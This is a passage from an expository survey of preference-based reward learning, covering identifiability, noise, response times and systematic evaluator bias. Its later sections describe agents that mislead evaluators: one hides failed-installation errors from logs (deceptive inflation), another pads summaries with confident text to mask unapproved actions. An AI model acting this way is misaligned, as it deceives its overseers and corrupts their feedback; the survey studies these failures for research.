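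Noisy choices would separate these two cases, but they still would not reveal a constant added to the reward at every step if the compared segments have equal length. Such a constant made the robot in the earlier example pace back and forth, and it can also reverse a goal completely. Suppose the office agent can close a customer's request in three steps or drag it out over ten, and each step has a reward of −1. The returns are −3 and −10. If the fitted reward is two points too high at every step, the returns become +3 and +10, and the agent does best by dragging out every request.

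As before, comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal the error, but comparing the two complete runs would. With β at 1, the true reward predicts that the owner picks the short run 99.9 per cent of the time, and the shifted reward predicts the opposite.

The constant is harmless if all runs have the same length, because they all gain the same amount. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers so often make simulated tasks last for a fixed time. It is also harmless in a discounted task that never ends, where it is just potential shaping with the same potential k in every state:

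γk − k = −(1 − γ)k

In a task that can end, the potential of the final state must be zero, so adding the constant is no longer potential shaping.

Comparing single-step segments also can't reveal the discount factor, γ. Suppose the agent can take two points now and stop, or take nothing now and three points at the next step. Waiting is worth 2.7 points if γ is 0.9 but 1.5 if γ is 0.5. Single-step comparisons can reveal the rewards of 0, 2 and 3, but not whether the owner would want the agent to wait. Most comparisons of language model responses are single-step.

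### Whether partial return is identifiable

Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, while Knox and colleagues proved that the partial return model is not generally identifiable. The results are compatible because the two groups assumed different data.

| | Skalse and colleagues | Knox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in a pair | Any lengths, including an empty segment | The same fixed length |
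| Discount factor | Known | Has to be inferred |
| What they ask | Which reward functions produce the same choices | Whether every best-fitting reward function has the same best policies as the true one |

Comparing a single step with an empty segment fixes the zero point of the reward, so a constant added to every step's reward would be detected. Knox and colleagues' evaluator never makes such a comparison. According to both papers, when actions have uncertain results, noiseless choices based on partial return can fail to identify the best policy, whatever the segments' lengths.

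The difference also explains why it helped, in the delivery experiments, to add pairs in which one van finished early.

### Choices based on regret

Knox and colleagues proved that choices based on regret always identify the best policies, even with segments of fixed length and an unknown discount factor. They assume that the evaluator picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and picks either segment with equal probability when their regret is equal. The result holds for any pattern of errors that meets these conditions, including no errors.

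The proof relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach. With unlimited data on every pair, the segments chosen at least half the time against every other segment are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, and a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only those actions. Any reward function that reproduces the choice probabilities must therefore have the same optimal segments and the same optimal policies.

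The gamble shows how judging by regret differs from judging by partial return. If a win is worth 11, taking the risk is the right decision, so an evaluator who judges by regret prefers the risky action even when it loses. If a win is worth 9, the same evaluator prefers the safe action even when the risky one wins.

The theorem shows that an evaluator who can recognise the best action in every state can pass this knowledge on through comparisons, but not that comparisons could reveal a best policy the evaluator doesn't know.

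Choices can also identify the best policies without identifying the reward. In the earlier example, the agent lost 1.5 points for asking for approval and 2 for skipping it, and regret-based choices depended only on the half-point difference. They would be the same if the agent lost 9.5 and 10 points instead and earned eight more points on the step leading up to the decision, because this change is potential shaping. The data would determine what the agent should do but not how much the owner minds unapproved actions.

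### When the evaluator can't choose

When an evaluator finds two behaviours impossible to compare, researchers usually discard the answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats such answers as a sign that the person's values conflict. Suppose one morning is three points better than another on time and three points worse on control. The total difference is zero, as it is between two identical mornings, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split in both cases. Drago and colleagues also let the evaluator answer "indifferent" or "incomparable". In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences on the separate values spread further apart.

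Unlimited answers of this kind provably determine the total score of every trajectory, but not the separate scores behind it. With two values, the data can't show which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of values fit the data, because the model uses only the total and the spread of the differences. For example, gaining three points on one value and losing three on another, with no change on the third, has the same total and spread as gaining about 1.73 on each of two values and losing about 3.46 on the third. An answer of "incomparable" can therefore show that values conflict without showing which ones. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows how many values there are.

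### Using the reward in a different environment

A developer may want to use a reward in a different situation from the one where the evaluator made the choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can fail badly when the data depend only on the average reward of each action.

For example, the earlier shortcut of sending a file without checking the address averages −4 points, compared with 0 for checking, when one file in ten goes to the wrong client. Other rewards for the two outcomes give the same average. Suppose new software then reduces the error rate to one in a hundred.

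| Reward if the file reaches the right client | Reward if it reaches the wrong client | Average with errors 1 time in 10 | Average with errors 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true reward) | −49 (true reward) | −4 | 0.5 |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 6 | −94 | −4 | 5 |

All three reward functions agree before the change and disagree after it. In fact, the average after the change could be any number L. If x is the reward for the right client and y is the reward for the wrong one, the only requirements are

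0.9x + 0.1y = −4
0.99x + 0.01y = L

These equations have a solution for every L. The same argument proves the general case. Two different probability distributions over the next state give two independent equations, so a reward function can be chosen to match the old average under the old distribution and give any average under the new one. This holds separately for each state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed.

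The theorem applies to demonstrations, with or without the usual kind of errors. It also applies to choices based on regret, because regret depends on an action's average result, not on what happened in a particular run. It does not apply to noisy choices based on partial return, because the evaluator can compare a run in which the file reached the right client with one in which it didn't. Regret is therefore better for finding the best policy from segments of fixed length, while partial return can be better for predicting what the owner would want after the environment changes. Neither determines rewards for steps that were impossible when the owner made the choices, such as payments by an agent that had no bank access at the time.

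Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger version. Even if the probabilities change only slightly, and in only one state, the reward functions that fit the old data can rank policies in the new environment as differently as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same is true of a small change in the discount factor if potential shaping doesn't change the data. In the contract example, without discounting, drafting and sending the contract is worth three points under both rewards and beats the standard letter, which is worth two. If γ falls to 0.5, the contract is worth 1.5 points under the original reward and 2.5 under the shaped one, so the letter is better under the original reward but worse under the shaped one.

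These worst cases prove that a misleading reward function fits the data, but not that a fitting procedure would choose it. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the allowed reward functions can avoid part of the problem, provided the true one is still allowed. For instance, the file example no longer works if the reward for a step can't depend on where the step leads, but potential shaping usually remains possible. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and finds that demonstrations in one fixed environment determine the reward only up to potential shaping, and not at all for whatever the demonstrator never encounters.

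Watching people in more than one environment can help. If the averages in the file example were known to be −4 before the software change and 0.5 after it, the two equations would give the true rewards of 1 and −49. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations by two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant exactly when the only potential shaping the two environments share is adding a constant. The paper also describes a case that meets its condition for transfer, but where the experts are only approximately optimal and the fitted reward performs very poorly in a new environment.

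### People who change their minds over time

The results so far assume that a person discounts by the same factor at every step. Psychological evidence suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. Hyperbolic discounting describes this by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt), where k is positive. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what behaviour reveals about such people.

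In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards earns 30. Going home earns nothing. If k is 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile before the person buys the membership:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it, while a resolute person buys it and exercises as planned.

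Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type. They prove that for any reward function, in nearly any task of limited length, another reward function produces identical behaviour but has a different best policy under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when the ordinary discount factor equals the weight the person gives the next step relative to the present (0.5 in the gym example). Even unlimited observation of such a person therefore cannot determine what an agent with ordinary discounting should do on their behalf.

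The theorem is about observed behaviour, but a related problem arises with pairwise choices. The person in the example would say in advance that they prefer buying a membership and exercising to buying one and going home, but at the gym they would say they prefer going home. No reward function with a constant discount factor can explain both answers, so a fitting procedure that assumes such a function must treat at least one answer as a mistake.

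## Random error and the strength of a preference

The office agent's owner may compare the same two mornings of its work twice and pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, even if the owner's values haven't changed. The Bradley–Terry model treats such reversals as random error and estimates a stronger preference when they are rarer. A single choice can't show how strong a preference is, but an agent needs this information when it can do better on one task only by doing worse on another.

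### Gains on one task and losses on another

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only ordinal data can always pick the best model available. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error in its response to one prompt, while model B improves the style and spelling of its responses to two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better if correcting the error is worth 100 units and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2.

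The proof needs only two models and two prompts. One model gives the better response to the first prompt, and the other gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree on which responses are better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their choices between responses will be identical, however many they make. Any method based on those choices will therefore recommend the same model to both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

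Developers face this problem because training rarely improves every response at once. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than before training.

The theorem covers error-free choices between responses to the same prompt. Choices between larger bundles can settle a trade-off without measuring how strong each preference is. For example, an owner who compares whole mornings may turn out to be indifferent between saving 20 minutes and avoiding an unapproved action. But people can't easily compare everything two language models might write. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two models is better.

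### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people directly how strong their preferences were. Five labellers read pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better one, though no money changed hands. The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and labellers reported that each took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. Some people tend to name larger sums than others, so the researchers divided each labeller's figures by the standard deviation of those figures.

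One high figure, 6.34, was for a question about common data structures, where the worse response was only a spreadsheet error message. One low figure, 0.13, was for two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one slightly more formal than the other.

The fitting procedure then looks for rewards whose differences match the stated amounts:

loss = Σ [r(better response) − r(worse response) − stated amount]²

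This identifies the best model if there are unlimited accurate answers and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. Whitfill and Slocum used a version that trains the language model directly, as DPO does.

They first compared training on stated amounts with DPO, using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 per cent. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the full dataset.

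| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The second model was no better overall at producing the preferred response, but it did better where labellers had named larger amounts and worse on style. This is the trade-off the method should make. The weighted figure mainly shows that training worked as designed, since the weights are the same kind of judgement as the training data. The three-prompt test is better evidence because the labellers judged the whole models separately.

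### What error rates measure

One reply to Whitfill and Slocum is that ordinary choices already show how strong a preference is, if the random errors in those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Suppose the office agent's owner likewise picks an email without a typo over one with a typo 99 per cent of the time, and picks sending a file to the right client over sending it to the wrong one just as often. With β at 1, the formula assigns 4.6 points to each difference. The error rates reflect how easily the owner can tell which option is better, rather than how much the difference matters.

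β may vary between questions. An owner might well choose less reliably between two long contracts than between two short emails. Fixing β at 1 for every question would then set the scale of the reward but could also misstate how large one difference in reward is relative to another. If the owner picks C over B 73 per cent of the time, C's reward is one point higher than B's if β is 1 for that question and four points higher if it is 0.25.

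Ties are less vulnerable to this problem. An even split means the scores are equal for any β above zero. The exchange rate of 20 minutes per unapproved action came from a tie, so it would still hold if β varied, although the value of a minute in points would not. But an owner who isn't paying attention also produces an even split.

Most preference datasets contain only one choice per pair, so the fitting procedure has to estimate each pair's error rate from similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the distribution of stated amounts is more peaked than the logistic curve, and count this against the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence, because the model describes errors on a single pair, while the distribution pools thousands of pairs.

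### Asking the same question again

The most direct way to measure random error is to repeat questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with moral choices about patients rather than AI agents. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 scenarios, and participants could attend up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the scenarios harder to recognise.

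For each repeated scenario, the researchers calculated how often people went against their own more common choice. In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, this happened at most 1 per cent of the time for three scenarios on which nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time for three that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. In a smaller study with simpler descriptions, people went against their usual choice about 5 to 10 per cent of the time on the scenarios meant to be controversial.

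These figures may be less reassuring than they sound. Someone who makes their usual choice 86 per cent of the time will give different answers 24 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. Because the measure counts whichever choice was more common, someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would score about 59 per cent on average.

To look for the cause, Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each participant's answers and used them to score the patients. On the controversial scenarios, participants were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Some of this correlation is probably automatic, because the data used to fit the weights included the repeated answers, and an even split in those answers pulls the two scores together.

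The evidence for other explanations is weaker. When a pop-up asked participants to confirm a choice, they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time, so slips of the mouse explain few reversals. Hurrying doesn't seem to explain them either, because on the controversial scenarios, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, a median of eight seconds compared with six for the others.

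The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two logistic regression models of the same person from different sessions predicted the same choice for 83 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. The figure was 89 per cent for artificial participants who followed a fixed rule without error, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from having only about 60 answers per session. An agent based on a single session of 60 answers could therefore be noticeably different if its owner had answered on another day.

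The study supports the assumption that people make more errors on close calls, but it also shows why error rates are a poor measure of strong preferences. People were at least 99 per cent consistent on all three uncontroversial scenarios, so their answers hardly show which of those preferences was strongest. With β at 1, 99 per cent consistency implies a difference of 4.6 points and 99.9 per cent implies 6.9, and telling the two apart takes hundreds of answers.

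### Why a fast choice suggests a strong preference

The time a person takes to choose may reveal differences in the strength of a preference that error rates miss. Psychologists often describe the timing of choices with the drift-diffusion model. The evaluator first spends some time reading the options, which is called non-decision time. Evidence then starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but on average moves towards the better option at a rate u, the difference in the options' scores. The evaluator picks the first option if the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and the second if it reaches −a. A more cautious evaluator has barriers further from zero, so takes longer and makes fewer errors.

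Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model in which

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵃᵘ)

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au), or a² if u = 0

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from zero towards one as au grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. The table gives predictions for an evaluator with a = 1, who takes ten seconds on average to choose when the options are equally good.

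| Difference in score | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither is better | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 2 | 98.2% | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

Doubling the difference from two to four hardly changes the choices but almost halves the decision time.

Decision times can also separate the strength of a preference from the evaluator's caution. If a pick of the first option counts as +1 and a pick of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals u/a. The choice percentages give au, and multiplying the two gives u². Two evaluators who both pick the better option 88 per cent of the time look the same from their choices alone. If one takes 7.6 seconds on average and the other 30.5, the model implies that the slower one has barriers twice as far from zero and a preference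 half as strong. This calculation assumes that evidence fluctuates equally for both.

### Response times in practice

Li and colleagues tested the idea on three existing datasets of people's choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated that person answering questions for a fixed amount of time. A learning system that used both choices and times found the person's favourite option more reliably than one that used only choices. A strategy of asking mostly about close calls did worse than both, because close calls take longer to answer and can't be identified in advance.

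Their method averages repeated answers to the same question, which most preference datasets don't have. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, removed this requirement. They first make rough estimates of the reward and of the expected decision time for each pair, then fit the final reward with a loss in which small errors in those estimates nearly cancel out. Their formulas imply that, when a is 1, an answer with its decision time contains about 1.2 times as much information as the answer alone if the scores differ by 0.5, and almost 190 times as much if they differ by 4.

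Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on pairs of computer-generated images, using the drift-diffusion model to simulate both the choices and the response times. They recovered the reward more accurately than with choices alone. Like the simulations by Li and colleagues, the experiment shows how much response times would help if people followed the model. They also assume that everyone has the same reward function.

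Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rely less on the exact form of the model. They rank each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward so that the differences in score follow the same order. Only the order within one annotator's answers counts, so it doesn't matter that some people are slower in general. Each ranking ends with a dummy item of strength zero. The probability that a comparison comes next in the ranking is

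e^(its difference in score) / Σ e^(difference in score of each item not yet ranked)

If the ranking contains just one comparison and the dummy, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

With simulated response times, the method matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Real response times did not help in MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' choices between language model responses. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points, but agreement measures how many people share a preference, not how strongly one person holds it.

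Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the response times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the responses on several criteria and justify their choices. Longer texts also take longer to read, so non-decision time varies from pair to pair. Crowdworkers get distracted too, and Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers. In the kidney study, where the task was short and the same throughout, the relationship was in the expected direction but weak. People who took longer on a controversial scenario were slightly less consistent on it in the larger study, with a correlation of −0.16, but the smaller study found no significant correlation.

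Even perfectly measured response times would not answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection. The owner of the office agent may notice a typo in a second but need a minute to realise that a file went to the wrong client. On the drift-diffusion model, these times would imply that the owner minds the typo more. The same model describes purely perceptual decisions, where a fast answer means the difference was easy to see.

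### "Same", "can't tell" and "incomparable"

People who have to pick one of two options may pick at random when neither seems better. Letting them answer "same" or "can't tell" turns some of this apparent error into usable information. "Same" suggests that the scores are close, which is direct evidence of an exchange rate. "Can't tell" suggests that the evaluator needs more information, for instance because the summary of a morning leaves out which actions had approval.

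Drago and colleagues point out that a person may answer "incomparable" because the question is unclear or lacks information, or because the options involve a real conflict, such as speed against safety. Their model covers only conflict. It gives each of four answers a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. "First is better" scores half the total difference across all values, and "second is better" scores the negative of that. "Indifferent" has a constant score. The score of "incomparable" rises with the standard deviation of the differences.

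The table shows the model applied to two mornings that may differ in time saved and in the owner's control. The constant for "indifferent" is 1, and the score for "incomparable" is √2 times the standard deviation.

| Lead of the first morning on time and control | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
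| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

Allowing these extra answers makes the model harder to fit. "Incomparable" is likely if the first morning leads by 3 on time and trails by 3 on control, and equally likely if the leads are reversed. It is unlikely halfway between, where the mornings are the same. The loss therefore has more than one low point, and a fitting procedure can settle in the wrong one. A convex loss would prevent this, but Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more values, no model that handles all four answers sensibly can have one.

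A developer also has to know why the owner answered "incomparable". If the reason was a vague summary, this model will wrongly infer a conflict between values. Separate buttons for "can't tell" and "incomparable" would help if evaluators used them consistently.

### Anchored ratings

Another option is to ask evaluators to judge each behaviour against a fixed standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from Thurstone's model and give each response its own average score r and its own spread s. The probability of choosing one response over another then depends on

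(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

As with β, choices cannot fix the scale, because doubling every average and every spread leaves this unchanged.

Fang and colleagues proved that two thresholds are enough to determine both the average and the spread. Suppose scores follow a normal curve, "acceptable" means a score of at least 0, and "good" means at least 2. If the owner calls a morning acceptable 84 per cent of the time and good 50 per cent of the time, its average score is 2 and lies one spread above 0, so the spread is also 2. If the owner instead calls it acceptable 98 per cent of the time and good still 50 per cent, the average is still 2 but the spread is only about 1.

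In practice, the method estimates these percentages from similar responses, because nobody rates each response many times. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. A Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters chose the right response 72 per cent of the time, a model with spreads but no anchors did so 73 per cent of the time, and the versions with anchors did so 78 to 82 per cent of the time. On another benchmark, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3 per cent and one of the anchored versions scored 58.2 per cent.

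Fang and colleagues derived the anchors from an existing reward model and from language models acting as judges, not from people, so the improvement may partly reflect information about good responses already encoded in those models. A person's anchors would also have to stay fixed. If the owner's idea of an acceptable morning becomes stricter after a bad week, the thresholds move, which changes the scale.

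### When grades make a ranking worse

Asking people how strongly they prefer an option can also add noise. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) compared graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", with plain choices. They ranked items by adding up each item's grades or by counting its wins. In their model, counting wins gives fewer errors once there are enough answers.

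Suppose the owner picks C over B 73 per cent of the time, and calls whichever morning they pick "slightly better" (one point) or "much better" (four points) at random. After 25 answers, adding up the points puts the two mornings in the wrong order about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.7 per cent for counting wins, because a few wrong choices given four points can outweigh many correct ones given one.

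The result depends on a strong assumption in Xu and colleagues' model, that the gap between two items affects which one wins but not the size of the winner's grade. Once the winner is known, the grade adds no information about the items, so a statistician who fitted the full model would ignore it. If people give higher grades to larger differences, grades contain information that win counts don't. The theorem also concerns only the order of the items. In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, the order of the two responses to each prompt was clear, but the developer still couldn't tell which model to release.

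## Systematic error, and whether it can be separated from values

Occasional errors, such as pressing the wrong button or wavering over a close call, tend to average out over many comparisons. Systematic errors do not, because they are always in the same direction. If the owner of the office agent favours whichever morning has the more confident summary, further comparisons will make the fitted weights more precise but no more accurate. The developer also has to decide whether the owner values confident summaries or is misled by them, and the choices alone may not show which.

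### Errors that more data entrench

With weights of 0.1 points per minute and −2 per unapproved action, the owner splits evenly between mornings A and B and picks C over B 73 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent starts adding a confident paragraph to its summary whenever it has acted without approval, and the paragraph makes the morning seem one point better. The owner now picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and C over B 88 per cent of the time, so the equations become

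20w₁ + w₂ = 1
30w₁ + w₂ = 2

These give w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −1. An unapproved action appears to matter as much to the owner as 10 minutes, when the true figure is 20. After 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of this exchange rate is about 5.5 minutes, so 20 is still barely plausible. After 10,000, the standard error is about half a minute, and the true figure looks impossible. Testing the weights on the pair left out of the fit doesn't reveal the problem. They correctly predict that the owner picks C over A 73 per cent of the time, because the summaries of A and C both contain the paragraph.

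A preference for whichever morning is on the left distorts the estimates much less. If it is also worth one point and the developer shuffles the sides at random, A and B still split evenly. C's share against B falls from 73 to 69 per cent, which lowers the estimated value of a minute to 0.08 points but leaves the exchange rate at 20 minutes. The developer can remove the remaining error by adding a term for the left-hand position to the fit, because the developer controls the position. But the agent adds its paragraph only when it has skipped approval, so no comparison in the data separates the effects of the two.

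Asking more people doesn't help if they share the same tendency. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, similarly warns that existing methods of supervising such agents have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

### What researchers have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried to identify the weaknesses in human supervision. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context; their values differ and conflict; their attention is limited; they are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise; and they can't verify work that requires expertise they lack. All of these except the disagreement over values are sources of error. The paper calls the cognitive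 and social properties of these judgements "strikingly under-examined". *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with some of the same authors, adds that researchers have rarely applied the long literature on biases to people judging open-ended text. The direct evidence is therefore patchy, and some of the clearest results are a few years old.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery experiments measured the effect of framing directly, and rewording the question alone raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Methods that ask labellers to put a price on the difference between two responses may be open to the same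 bias. The paper also cites evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values.

People also respond to length and tone. When Arena added response length and formatting to its Bradley–Terry fit in 2024, length influenced visitors' choices most. Some of that effect may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more of what the visitor wanted. A preference for confident answers is harder to justify, since Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that non-experts judge experts by their tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals.

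Evaluators also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in a large set of human preference data, agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. An owner who thinks approvals waste time may favour a summary that calls them unnecessary. The inferred values would then combine the owner's dislike of waiting with their preference for being agreed with.

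Limited attention has the most worrying measured effect. In 2024 Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer from a language model, before and after the model went through standard RLHF training. The training made people 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to questions about long texts, and 18 points more likely to accept them on programming tasks, although the models had not become better at either. UK AISI adds that people who audit agents will have to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they see is fine, which people find hard.

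### When the evaluator sees only part of a run

A careful and unbiased evaluator can still make systematic errors if part of the agent's behaviour is hidden. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators misread the hand's movements. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when people judge runs from incomplete records. They assumed that an evaluator considers every run that could have produced the record, weighs each by how likely it seems, and averages the returns. Choices then follow

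P(first record over second) = σ(β[believed return of first − believed return of second])

The usual fitting procedure assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the return that the evaluator believes the agent achieved, and training then finds the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. Stopping after the drivers earns 1 point, installing both earns 11, and a failed CUDA installation with an error message in the log brings the total to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5 in this version, and its log looks exactly like the one left by an agent that stopped after the drivers.

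Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log that ends after the drivers thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure. The evaluator therefore values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points. The table gives average results for this case and for one in which the installation rarely succeeds and the evaluator is more suspicious.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, 50% success | Believed return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | Believed return, 90% suspicion |
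|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try the installation and log any error, but hiding errors looks better as long as the evaluator's suspicion is below 83 per cent. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent makes its work look better by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to leave an informative log. This is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates its work less.

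Lang and colleagues assumed that a given run always leaves the same record. They proved that if training then produces behaviour that looks best without being best, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best behaviour. The result also applies to DPO, because the choices are the same whether or not the developer fits a separate reward.

A developer who knew what evaluators believed could include those beliefs in the fit. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated tests where the usual fit had failed, but not in the fourth, which had 50 per cent suspicion. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for the two. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors therefore fits the data as well as the correct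 one. In real tasks the developer would also have to find out what each evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them, or letting evaluators question the agent.

The office agent's owner has the same problem with any summary that leaves out unapproved actions. The developer can solve it by showing a full log of actions, as long as the owner reads and understands it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that "human approval does not indicate correctness" on tasks where people can't tell good work from bad even when they can see everything.

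### Why choices cannot reveal their own errors

All the examples so far assumed that someone knew the owner's true values. A developer has only the choices, and many combinations of values and errors can explain them. The Bradley–Terry formula contains the simplest case. Reversing the signs of both β and the scores changes nothing:

σ(β[score A − score B]) = σ((−β)[(−score A) − (−score B)])

The choices that gave weights of 0.1 for saving time and −2 for unapproved actions, with β at 1, fit weights of −0.1 and 2 equally well with β at −1. In this second interpretation, the owner dislikes saving time, likes unapproved actions, and tends to pick the morning that is worse by their own values. Developers rule this out by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but doesn't come from the data.

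Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Their paper concerns a person acting in an environment, but choosing between two of an agent's behaviours is also an action, so the argument applies to comparisons as well.

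| How the owner might choose | What the owner might value |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the better morning | Saving time and keeping control |
| Usually picks the worse morning | Wasting time and losing control |
| Gives the same answers whatever they value | Nothing |
| Gives whichever answer is most rewarding to give | Giving exactly these answers |

When we know how a person chooses, observing them in several environments can resolve some of the ambiguity about their values. It can't tell us which of these four explanations is right, because all four can be extended to any new choice. An agent also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

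Scientists normally choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanation that the person would give the same answers whatever they valued needs only that shortest behaviour program and a few extra lines, so it is close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

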